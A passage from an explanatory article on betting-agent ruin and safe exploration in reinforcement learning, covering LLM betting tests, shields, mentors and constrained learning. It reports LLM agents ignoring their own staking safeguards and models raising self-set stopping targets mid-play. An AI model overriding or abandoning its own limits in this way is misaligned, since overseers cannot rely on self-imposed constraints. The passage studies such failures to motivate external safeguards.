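Profit is possible in this test, but it seems to require betting very selectively. A person with two years' experience of football models, given a week to prepare, made only 39 bets and finished 5.1% ahead. By that bettor's own probabilities, the strategy still had a 38% chance of losing money over the season.

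### Plans that the agent does not carry out

In many runs, the models also failed to apply their own safeguards. In seven of the 25, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly fraction, but repeated tool-call errors prevented it from using the function. It then accidentally bet 98% of its remaining bankroll on the Burnley-Luton match. In another run, Kimi K2.5 overrode its own calculation and staked its entire remaining bankroll on its last bet.

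A limit built into the betting tool would have blocked both of these bets, however confused the model was, whereas a limit in the model's own code works only if the model runs that code. A cap on each bet may not be enough, though. One Gemini 3.1 Pro run placed 13 bets on a single matchday, together worth 38% of its bankroll, and never recovered. The bets averaged about 3% each, so a 5% cap per bet could have let most or all of them through. A cap on the total staked per day would have prevented the run from betting that much.

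One profitable run shows that a working limit on stakes can protect an agent from its own mistakes. An Opus 4.6 model tested its strategy on past seasons and found an absurd return of 9,858%, because a mistake had let the answers leak into the test. But it staked only a quarter of the Kelly fraction, with a cap of 8% of the bankroll, and finished the season 21.5% ahead. Luck probably explains much of the profit, since four other runs of the same model lost money.

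### When a cap misses the mistake

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) studied games in which no betting strategy can have a positive expected gain. In the main game, a language model starts with $100 and plays a slot machine that pays three times the stake with a probability of 30%. The model can stop at any time, and because each bet loses 10% of the stake on average, stopping at once maximises its expected wealth.

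The researchers tested six models, all small or fairly old. When every bet had to be $10, each model went bankrupt in 0% to 3% of its games. When the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% for Gemma-2-9B to 72% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. The increase could come from having a choice or from placing larger bets, because the models that could choose could also bet much more than $10.

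To separate them, Lee and colleagues ran three of the models again with the same maximum bet for both groups. One group had to bet exactly the maximum each round, and the other could bet any amount up to it. At a maximum of $70, 7% of games with a fixed stake ended in bankruptcy, against 53% of games with a free choice. The free bettors staked less per round but went bankrupt more often at all four maximums tested, because they kept playing. With a fixed stake of $70, GPT-4o-mini refused to bet at all in 64% of games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose its stake, it always placed a first bet and always bet again after a first loss.

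Among free bettors, lowering the cap from $70 to $10 cut the average bankruptcy rate from 53% to 10%, but the gap with fixed betting was still seven percentage points at $10.

A further experiment with LLaMA-3.1-8B shows where the trouble starts. The researchers gave the model a little more freedom in each condition.

| Betting rule | Bankruptcy | Bet again after first loss | Mean rounds played | Mean stake |
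|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake fixed at $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $67.8 |
| Model chooses once, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $36.6 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $30.9 |
| Model chooses every round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $31.1 |

Letting the model choose a stake once or raising the maximum from $70 to $100 made little difference. Bankruptcy jumped from 5% to 85% when the model could choose a new stake each round. Its stakes were slightly smaller in that case, but it always bet again after a first loss and played about eight times as many rounds. Multiplying rounds by stakes gives about $490 wagered per game. The expected loss on that amount is $49, compared with a loss of about $7 when the model chose only once.

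Lee and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from choosing a new stake after a loss, when a gambler may try to win the money back. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of that stake's size from the effect of deciding to keep playing, because the two changed together. Either way, a cap on stakes still lets the model make the harmful decision repeatedly, while a rule that fixes the stake in advance largely prevents it.

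A constraint therefore has to remove the decision in which the error occurs. The agent that believed its chance of winning was 62% erred only in how much it staked, so a cap on stakes corrected its mistake. A rule to stop after the first loss would end that agent's play after about two rounds on average and forfeit nearly all the growth. For a model at the slot machine, the same rule would prevent most of the losses without giving up any expected gain, since the best policy there is not to play.

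An agent's self-imposed limits may fail because it can change them. In a second game, Lee and colleagues offered the models a safe exit and three gambles that lose money on average. When they asked the models to set their own target, bankruptcy rose from about 19% to 36% of games. The models could have used the target to decide when to stop, but they often raised it during play. Counting only targets that a model stated outright, they did so in 25% to 37% of those games.

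Better information may also help, and it doesn't restrict the agent's options. In another slot-machine test with a $70 cap, the researchers told the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best. When the models could choose their stakes, this advice cut the bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 15% to zero for Gemma-2-9B, and from 82% to 47% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. Fixing the stake without giving the advice helped LLaMA-3.1-8B more, cutting its rate to 6%.

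## Learning when some mistakes cannot be undone

A bettor who misjudges the odds can learn from the losses and bet better, as long as some money remains. Reinforcement learning programs also learn from their mistakes. But if an action ends the game, a learner without outside help can discover this only by taking the action, when it is too late to use the knowledge.

### Why the usual guarantees leave out ruin

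Theorists judge a learner by its regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy would have. They usually look for sublinear regret, where total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round tends to zero. Suppose a learner has ten actions that each give a reward between zero and one per round, and it spends 1,000 rounds finding the best one. It loses at most 1,000 units of reward during those rounds, which averages out to 0.1 units per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.001 over a million.

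The calculation works because no single mistake loses the agent more than one unit. A trap is a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which it does badly. A mistake that leads into a trap loses the agent the earnings of every later round. This loss grows in proportion to the horizon, so a longer horizon does not reduce the average loss per round.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with regret guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour. Researchers treat this as safe by assuming either that the agent can get from any state to any other or that someone returns it to the start after each attempt. These assumptions suit a program learning chess, which can always begin another game, but not a car on a public road.

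Another approach is to measure regret only from the agent's current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that an agent in a trap then counts as successful, since no policy could do better from there.

### Two doors

Suppose a learner must choose between two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of one unit every round for the rest of the game. The other ends the game with no reward. The learner cannot come back through either door. In world A the left door is safe, and in world B the right door is safe.

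The two worlds look exactly alike until the learner opens a door, so it opens the left door with the same probability *q* in both. Over *T* rounds it earns *qT* on average in world A and (1 − *q*)*T* in world B. The best policy earns *T* in either world, so the learner's regret is

(1 − *q*)*T* in world A and *qT* in world B.

These add up to *T*, so at least one is *T*/2 or more. In that world the learner loses at least half a unit per round on average, however long the game lasts. More computing power would not help, because there is nothing to learn before the decision. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

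A learner that opens neither door still accumulates regret. If it earns 0.3 units a round by staying in the corridor, its regret is 0.7*T* in both worlds, which is worse than opening a door at random. If it earns 0.6 units a round there, staying is better than a random choice, but its regret still grows by 0.4 units a round forever.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a similar result for a learner that can always abstain and earn zero. Acting earns at most one unit but can lose any amount. If every situation is very different from anything familiar, acting might earn one unit each time, or a single action might lose an amount proportional to the whole horizon. The learner does badly in the first case if it never acts and in the second if it acts even once, and it can't find out which case it is in by abstaining.

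Liaw and Plaut do find a learner with sublinear regret when all situations come from one fixed distribution. It acts only within a trusted region around a familiar situation, and this region grows with the horizon. The learner knows from the start that its usual policy works in the familiar situation and that abstaining is always safe. It also relies on similar situations having similar rewards.

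### Exploring until destroyed

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study asymptotic optimality, a weaker goal than sublinear regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment (one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate), its expected future reward eventually approaches the best it could achieve from wherever it is. An agent in a trap meets this standard, but the standard still forces agents to explore dangerously.

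Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions *n* times and then never tries it again. Another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in that environment one more attempt brings the maximum reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers both environments, so it has to make the attempt. The same argument applies after every further attempt, so the agent repeats every computable sequence of actions infinitely often in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the real environment does not already offer nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found such a reward could stop exploring.

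Suppose that one of these sequences destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time the agent tries it. The chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*n*, which tends to zero. The agent is therefore certain to be destroyed eventually, unless it loses the opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call losing that opportunity incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability before it could no longer harm itself. They accept that the word does not fit a chess program, which never had such an opportunity.

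An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs can avoid this outcome by giving up on exploration. In one of Cohen and colleagues' examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives nothing until some unknown round and 1 from then on, but the agent believes there is a 50% chance that this round never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action in the first round raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to 0.59. If the agent tries it at round 100 and gets nothing, a further try is worth at most 0.46, which is less than 0.5, so the agent sticks to the safe action. It may miss higher rewards that start at round 101, but Cohen and colleagues consider its choice reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly, and it was sensible not to test the idea.

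### Exploring only where return is possible

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) restricts the agent to policies that would let it return to its starting point with at least a set probability, such as 98%, if someone recalled it at a random moment. Among these policies, the agent picks the one expected to yield the most reward and new information.

An agent can explore safely only if it knows how to get back. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other leaves the agent stuck. If the agent cannot tell which is which, going out is unsafe even though a way home exists. Deciding whether any acceptable policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no one knows an efficient method for every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It guarantees safety but also rejects some policies that are safe enough.

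They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a real two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to five degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. The table shows how much each version reduced uncertainty about the terrain, measured as a fall in entropy.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
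|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 98% | 7,680 |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. Even the 98% requirement more than doubled what the rover learned, and the 70% requirement multiplied it by 11. A requirement of 100% made exploration impossible. These figures come from a single area, but in randomly generated grid worlds the constraint also increased the share of squares explored.

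The constraint helped because, without it, the rover planned as if it could always drive back. Once the constraint was tight enough to correct this error, tightening it further only reduced exploration.

The rover also had information that the learner in front of the two doors lacks. It started with height measurements from orbit and could measure slopes at a distance before driving down them. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) instead gives its learner an initial set of states known to be safe, which the learner uses to infer whether nearby states are safe.

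Requiring a way back rules out every one-way trip, even one to somewhere better. A rover under this rule cannot enter a crater it can't climb out of, even if the crater is full of valuable minerals. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's small grid worlds, one step was expected to reveal far more new information than any other, but there was a one-in-five chance that the way back was blocked. The explorer refused the step when it was required to have a 100% chance of being able to return, and took it when the required chance was lower.

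### Asking a mentor

A learner can also get information about danger from someone who already has it. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, handing over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over tends to zero. In a ten-by-ten grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to avoid traps when it acts on its own.

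Plaut and colleagues made avoiding catastrophe the goal itself in their 2024 paper. The payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of getting through the whole period. Write *x*ₜ for the situation in round *t* and μₜ for the payoff. The agent's regret is

∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, mentor's action) − ∏ μₜ(*x*ₜ, agent's action).

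Multiplying the chances of surviving each round gives a much stricter test than averaging them. Suppose an agent faces a 10% risk per round when the horizon is 100 rounds, and a 1% risk per round when it is 10,000. The average risk is lower over the longer horizon, but the chance of surviving every round drops from 0.003% to practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just regret per round, to tend to zero.

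The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the present situation. Without any help, the agent faces the two-door problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that occasional help is not enough either, unless something limits how complicated the mentor's policy can be. Without such a limit, if the share of rounds in which the agent asks tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to one. In the worst case, then, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

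A numerical version of their construction shows how this happens. Suppose there are a million rounds, and the situation in each is a random point between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the edges of the section to one in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies independently between sections, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to infer the safe action in another. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and will be wrong in about half of them. It then makes about 450,000 mistakes with an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

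### What makes asking work

The agent can succeed if it makes two assumptions about the mentor. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The other, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then

|μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μₜ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · (distance between *x* and *x*′)

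for some constant *L*. Copying the mentor's action from a nearby situation therefore adds only a little risk. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a spot of 3.1 mm. If the danger jumps sharply at 3 mm, the assumption fails for a measure of distance based on size alone.

The agent keeps a weighted list of policies that the mentor might be following. At random times it asks the mentor what to do, and it lowers the weight of any policy that disagrees with the answer. In each round it draws a policy from the list, with heavier policies more likely. If the mentor has chosen the action that policy recommends in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

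The weights limit how often the agent makes mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if a single number describes each situation, the number of mistakes over *T* rounds grows like *T*^(1/3) and the loss from each shrinks like *T*^(−2/3), so total regret shrinks like *T*^(−1/3). The share of rounds in which the agent asks a question also tends to zero, but more slowly, like *T*^(−1/6).

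The 2025 sequel by Plaut and colleagues adds ordinary rewards. The agent now acts in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible and nobody resets it. Its regret is the mentor's expected total reward minus its own when both start from the same state. An agent that falls into a trap the mentor avoids therefore adds to its regret in every later round.

Plaut and colleagues prove this in three steps. They first show that a learner that sees the correct action in every round still does well if it sees that action only in randomly chosen rounds. They then make the learner ask for help in unfamiliar states, which brings its total regret from catastrophes to zero as the horizon grows. Finally, they prove that any learner with this property also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor. To do so, they split the learner's loss into the part from being in worse states than the mentor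 and the part from choosing worse actions in those states.

In this setting, regret per round and the rate at which the agent asks questions both tend to zero, but total regret may not. An early mistake, even an unlikely one, can lose the agent up to *T* rounds of reward, so the last step multiplies the earlier bound by about *T*.

The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If *n* numbers describe each state, the bounds on regret per round and on how often the agent asks questions shrink roughly like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Halving them takes a horizon 16 times as long when *n* is one, and about four million times as long when *n* is ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two states are. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

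In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make an idealised agent cautious by changing what it believes about rewards. Real rewards lie between zero and one, but the agent also considers a large negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever it expects its future rewards to be too low, and also at random times, which become less frequent.

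In almost all rounds, this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor would from the same position. That guarantee alone does not rule out traps, because it compares the two only from the agent's current position. A second theorem shows that the agent's own choices never cause a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has caused it. Ebtekar and Cohen accept that no agent can guarantee its safety in fully general environments without outside guidance.

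### Learning on a limited budget

Ruin can also come from a series of small losses. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, without knowing their average rewards. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, give the learner a starting budget *B* and rewards between −1 and 1. Ruin occurs in the first round in which

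*B* + (sum of all rewards so far) ≤ 0,

and the learner must then stop. One of their examples is a medical trial that an ethics committee will end if patients do too badly.

An earlier version of the paper reported sublinear regret for a learner that knows the horizon and whose rewards are −1, 0 or 1. Its benchmark already accounted for the extra risk of ruin from not knowing the arms. The revised version concludes that no policy can achieve sublinear survival regret.

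Early mistakes matter so much here because they raise the chance of going broke. Suppose a learner starts with three units and chooses between two arms each round. One arm wins a unit 60% of the time, the other wins a unit 40% of the time, and both lose a unit otherwise. By the gambler's ruin formula, a learner that always plays the better arm has a 29.6% chance of going broke. If it plays the worse arm once, at the start, the chance rises to 34.6%. That lowers its average return over the whole horizon by about 0.01 units a round, or 7% of the best possible return. The learner cannot reliably avoid this mistake because it cannot know at the start which arm is better.

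Riou and colleagues therefore look for a policy that no other policy can beat in one case without doing worse in another. Their basic method divides the budget equally among the arms. It favours arms that have given high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and drops any arm that has used up nearly all its share. The learner goes broke only if every arm loses its share. With ten units and the same two arms, the chance of this is 13%, compared with 1.7% for someone who knows which arm is better. A learner that stayed with one arm throughout would match the 1.7% if it picked the better arm, but would certainly go broke if it picked the worse one.

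This caution can leave the learner with a mediocre arm, because it may drop the best one after a few unlucky results. Riou and colleagues' full algorithm therefore gives every arm a larger allowance as total wealth grows. They tested it with three arms, a budget of nine and a horizon of 20,000 rounds. The first arm gains 0.10 a round on average but has a 13% chance of ruining a learner that plays only that arm. The second gains 0.05 and has a 0.2% chance of ruin, and the third loses money.

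Thompson sampling, a standard method that ignores ruin, went broke in about a quarter of 200 runs. The cautious method without growing allowances usually survived much longer, but it often played a worse arm to the end and earned about as little as Thompson sampling. The full algorithm, with its allowances tuned to the horizon, clearly did best. *Survival Multiarmed Bandits with Bootstrapping Methods* (2024) finds a similar trade-off between survival and the average final budget, which the designer can control by choosing how heavily to penalise ruin.

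### When the best rewards lie behind a one-way door

The claim that banning irreversible losses raises returns is hardest to defend when the best reward also requires an irreversible step, as in the two-door example. A rule against irreversible steps keeps the learner in the corridor, and so does requiring that it be able to return, because the good room has no way back either.

Suppose each door is equally likely to be the safe one, and an informant who is right 90% of the time says which door is dangerous. The table shows the average return per round for a learner that opens a door at random whenever the rules allow.

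| Rule | Corridor pays 0.3 | Corridor pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Open neither door | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Do not open the door that the informant calls dangerous | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the poorer corridor, a complete ban lowers the average return by 40%, while banning only the door the informant warns about raises it by 80%. If the informant were right only half the time, the second ban would achieve nothing.

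With the richer corridor, even the complete ban raises the return, but whoever imposes it has to know how dangerous the doors are. If nine in ten such doors led to good rooms, choosing at random would earn 0.9, and the ban would lower the return by a third.

A ban on unfamiliar irreversible actions can therefore raise the returns of a learner that would otherwise explore blindly, but only if the learner has outside information about what is dangerous. The Mars rover got this information from orbital measurements, and Mentee got it from a mentor. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions before the learner can carry them out, also needs this information from an outside source.

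A mentor's knowledge also limits what the agent can gain. If the mentor always stays in the poorer corridor, an agent that copies the mentor has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, yet it earns 0.7 units a round less than the best policy. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent would have the same problem if none of its mentors ever opened a door. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy that when the number of states is finite, the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and always has some chance of taking the best one. In the corridor, this requires a mentor who knows which door is safe and sometimes opens it.

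## What experiments with constrained reinforcement learning show

In theory, a constraint can raise a learner's returns by supplying information about danger that the learner lacks. Researchers have tested this on learning programs in games, grid worlds and simulated robots. Many report that the constrained program learned faster or earned more, while others report that it earned less. Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things:

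- reward during training, while the learner is still making mistakes
- speed of learning, or how many steps the learner needs to find a good policy
- final reward with the constraint still in place
- final reward after someone removes the constraint

An agent trained under a constraint may fail less from the start of training, but fail often once the constraint is removed. The proof that a constraint cannot improve the best achievable return applies only to finished policies, so it leaves open whether a constraint speeds up learning.

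### How a shield works

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield, which blocks unsafe actions, from a safety rule and a rough model of the environment. One of their examples is a controller for a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. After opening or shutting the inlet valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before switching it again. An open valve lets in one to two litres a second, and up to one litre a second flows out.

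A program computes the shield in advance, assuming the worst flows the model permits. It rules out states from which failure could become unavoidable, as in the backward search described earlier. Opening the valve can add six litres before the controller is allowed to shut it again, so the shield blocks opening when the level is above 93 litres.

The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or replace the learner's choice if it is unsafe. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can have the learner treat its original choice as a mistake or assign that choice the reward from the replacement.

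A shield can speed up learning because the learner wastes no time on fatal actions and its attempts last longer, so they reach a reward more often. It can slow learning by blocking the quickest route to a reward, forcing the learner to find a longer one. It can also prevent the learner from getting any evidence that crashing is bad, because the learner never crashes.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on robots in two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and *Seaquest*, an Atari submarine game. They report that the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every task. In the tank task, both kinds of learner found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented safety violations and did not change the score.

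In the larger grid world, only one version of the shielded learner found the best path. It ranked three actions at each step, which let it learn about several at once, and was not penalized for blocked actions. Versions that proposed a single action or were penalized for each correction settled on worse paths. The advantage in that task therefore depended on how the learner used the shield's corrections as well as on avoiding crashes.

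### When rewards are rare

Shields help most when a learner would otherwise seldom reach a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments on six grid tasks in which the learner sees only part of its surroundings and rewards are rare. In one task, the learner has to find the exit of a maze with hidden traps. An untrained learner moves at random and falls into a trap after about 12 steps. With a shield, it cannot fall in, and it reaches the exit after about 47 steps. The shielded learner therefore discovered early that the exit brings a reward, and it learned much faster.

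An unshielded learner can also become too cautious. In another task, a learner earns 1,000 points for reaching the opposite corner, loses one point per step, and loses 1,000 if a patrolling robot catches it. Unshielded learners settled in a corner the patrols could not reach and averaged −100 points, although the best policy averages 991. A shielded learner has no reason to hide, because the patrols cannot catch it whatever it tries.

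The shield made little difference in a task where the learner had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. It raised the chance that random moves would reach the door only from about 1% to 8%. The actions it blocked would rarely have led to a collision, and the learner often had an equally good alternative.

### Taking the shield away

Könighofer, one of the researchers behind the 2017 shields, later helped test what happens without them. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. A snake wins by eating all its apples first or by cutting off its rival. While the learner's snake moves along a corridor, a program calculates the collision risk of each possible turn at the next crossing, and the shield blocks the turns that are too risky. Calculating the risk 17 steps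 ahead took less than a second, whereas an earlier method needed about six hours to compute a shield in advance for a similar game.

Shielded learners earned more than unshielded ones during training. The strict shield in the table blocks moves with more than a 1% risk of collision, and the lenient one blocks only moves with more than a 50% risk. The researchers then tested an aggressive learner, whose rewards encouraged it to cut off its rival, over 1,000 games with the strict shield and 1,000 with no shield.

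| Training | Mean reward, tested without shield | Wins | Mean reward, tested with shield | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.1 | 870 | 96.0 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 39.1 | 698 | 93.3 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 60.3 | 776 | 97.5 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked moves | 45.1 | 741 | 96.9 | 925 |

The learner that had trained without a shield earned twice as much as the learner that had trained with the strict shield when both were tested without one. All four learners did about equally well when tested with a shield. Training with a shield therefore brought almost no lasting benefit here and left the learner dependent on the shield.

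Penalizing blocked moves closed only part of the gap. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that agents learn less from these penalties than from real crashes, because a blocked move might not have led to a crash until several steps later.

The table also shows a clear gain from a constraint. The learner trained without a shield earned almost 18 more points per game when tested with one. It was still making mistakes, and the shield prevented them.

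A shield can be too strict, however. For a more cautious learner that concentrated on eating apples, the strict shield gave slightly lower rewards during training than the lenient one. The strict shield kept the snake away from apples whenever there was even a small risk of collision, which gave the rival time to finish first.

Carr and colleagues also removed their shield, but the benefit lasted. They trained a learner with a shield for 1,000 episodes (complete attempts at the task), then either switched the shield off at once or applied it less and less often while the learner kept training. The table shows how often the learner broke the safety rules over 5,000 episodes, averaged across the six tasks.

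| Treatment | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Never shielded | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Always shielded | 0 | 0 |

When the shield was removed gradually, the learner's reward stayed close to that of a learner with a permanent shield. The difference from the *Snake* results probably has two causes. Carr's learner could correct its mistakes after the shield weakened, whereas the snakes' policies were already fixed when the tests began. Carr's learner also had trouble finding any reward without a shield, while an unshielded snake encounters plenty of both apples and crashes.

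### Shields that ration risk

The original shields block every action that could lead to failure. The *Snake* shield allows some risk but looks only a few steps ahead, so it cannot guarantee a limit on the total risk over a whole game. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) presents a shield that guarantees such a limit.

Their agent starts with an allowance *q*, such as a 5% probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. For each state *s*, a program first computes β(*s*), a close upper estimate of the lowest probability of disaster that any policy could achieve from there. Whenever the agent takes an action *a*, it divides its allowance among the states that might come next, giving each an allowance α(*s*′) such that

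Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · α(*s*′) ≤ *q* and α(*s*′) ≥ β(*s*′).

Suppose the agent has a risk allowance of 5%, and an action leads to a ledge with a probability of 10% and to a corridor otherwise. If the lowest achievable risk from the ledge is 30%, the action uses at least 3 percentage points of the allowance. That leaves at most 2 points, which gives the agent an allowance of about 2.2% in the corridor. If the lowest risk from the ledge were 60%, the action would need at least 6 points, so the agent could take it only as part of a random choice that included a safer action.

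The researchers combined this shield with proximal policy optimisation, the standard algorithm that learned to overbet on the coin in the earlier experiment. In four grid tasks, where the agent had to avoid bombs or lava, the shielded learner reached the maximum reward of one or came very close. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the unshielded one. The gap was much larger in the two lava tasks, because the unshielded learner headed straight for the goal while the shielded one had to find a bridge or a way round.

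These grid tasks give one point for reaching a goal, even by a long detour, so the best safe policy scores nearly as high as the best unsafe one. In a fifth task, no safe policy scores nearly as high. The learner must keep a data buffer from running empty over 40 steps, and it loses a point for each step the buffer is empty. Packets leave on 70% of steps. Fast filling adds a packet on 90% of steps and slow filling on 10%, but the learner may use fast filling at most half the time and is allowed only a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit.

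Fast filling all the time would add 36 packets on average, more than the 28 needed to meet demand. Using it half the time adds only 20, so the buffer tends to run down. The shielded learner improved with training, but its average reward stayed below zero, and more training cannot make up for the packets lost to the limit on fast filling.

### Penalties that change during training

A shield needs a model that shows which actions are dangerous. Lagrangian training needs only a signal each time the learner breaks a rule. It repeats three steps:

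1. The learner acts for a while, and the program adds up the cost of its violations.
2. The program adjusts the multiplier λ, which sets the penalty per unit of cost, to max(0, λ + *k* · (cost − limit)), where *k* is a small step size.
3. The learner changes its policy to increase its reward minus λ times its cost.

Penalizing constraint violations can speed up learning when rewards are rare, because the learner gets feedback as soon as it breaks a constraint. But it has to break constraints to find out about them, and its goal keeps changing.

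The multiplier often rises faster than it falls. Suppose the limit is 25 units of cost per episode and *k* is 0.01. If the learner's cost is 125, the multiplier rises by 1 in a single update. Even if the cost then drops to zero, its minimum, the multiplier falls by only 0.25 per update. One very bad episode can therefore make the learner too cautious for several updates.

A common refinement, PID control, also accounts for how fast the cost is changing. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* reports that, in simulated walking tasks, learners with this kind of penalty fluctuated much more than those trained with a form of early termination, even after the researchers tuned the settings.

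### Ending the episode at a violation

Early termination ends an episode as soon as the learner breaks a rule. The learner forfeits all later rewards, so it has a reason to avoid violations without a separate penalty. This can save training time, because a robot that has fallen over does not spend the rest of the episode on the ground. It can also slow learning, because early attempts are short and the learner rarely gets past the first hazard. If rewards are negative, termination can encourage violations, because a learner that loses a point per step loses fewer points when the episode ends early.

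The 2026 paper uses a softer version, in which the simulation continues after a violation but later rewards count for less. A violation of size *c* multiplies the current reward and all later ones by

exp(−λ*c*),

where λ now sets how strongly violations count. If λ is 0.9, one violation of size one reduces these rewards to 41% of their value, and a second reduces them to 17%. In some of the tests, λ starts at zero and rises over the first 500,000 steps, so the learner can explore forbidden areas before the rule takes full effect. The rule therefore works as a penalty, not a hard constraint.

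In experiments with soft termination, simulated bodies learned to walk under limits on speed, the force of each footstep and the strain on joints. With the most complex body, which has 90 muscles, the learner reached its most human-like gait after 21 million steps. An earlier method, which kept adjusting a penalty for effort, took 90 million steps. The best gaits were similar, with 62.9% and 64.6% agreement with human walking.

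Extra limits also seemed to increase the reward the learner earned. With only the speed limit, the bodies used more muscle effort than with the full set of limits, although the reward favoured low effort in both cases. The speed limit alone also allowed the low-effort gait, so the learner had probably failed to find it, and the extra limits appear to have guided the search towards it.

Some learners give too much credit to actions taken shortly before an episode ends early. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied robots that learn to reach a goal from the places they reached after each action. The standard method gives the same total credit to what followed an action, whether the robot fell after ten steps or walked steadily for 500. With a discount factor of 0.99, ten steps make up 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, of the discounted future, and 500 steps make up over 99%,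 so the short run should count about a tenth as much.

Li and colleagues corrected these weights and also made the robot favour actions that made it more likely to survive. Average time at the goal rose in all 12 tasks. It rose from 277 to 684 steps out of 1,000 for a four-legged robot on open ground, and from 22 to 266 for a humanoid. Most of the improvement came from favouring survival. In five tasks, however, the number of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at all fell.

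The experiment shows that a learner can lose much of a termination rule's benefit if it doesn't account for the future rewards it loses by failing. Both versions faced the same rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much the rule itself helps or hurts. Giving survival five times the weight that the theory calls for generally kept the robots going longer, but whether they spent more time at the goal depended on the task.

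### Results on the standard benchmarks

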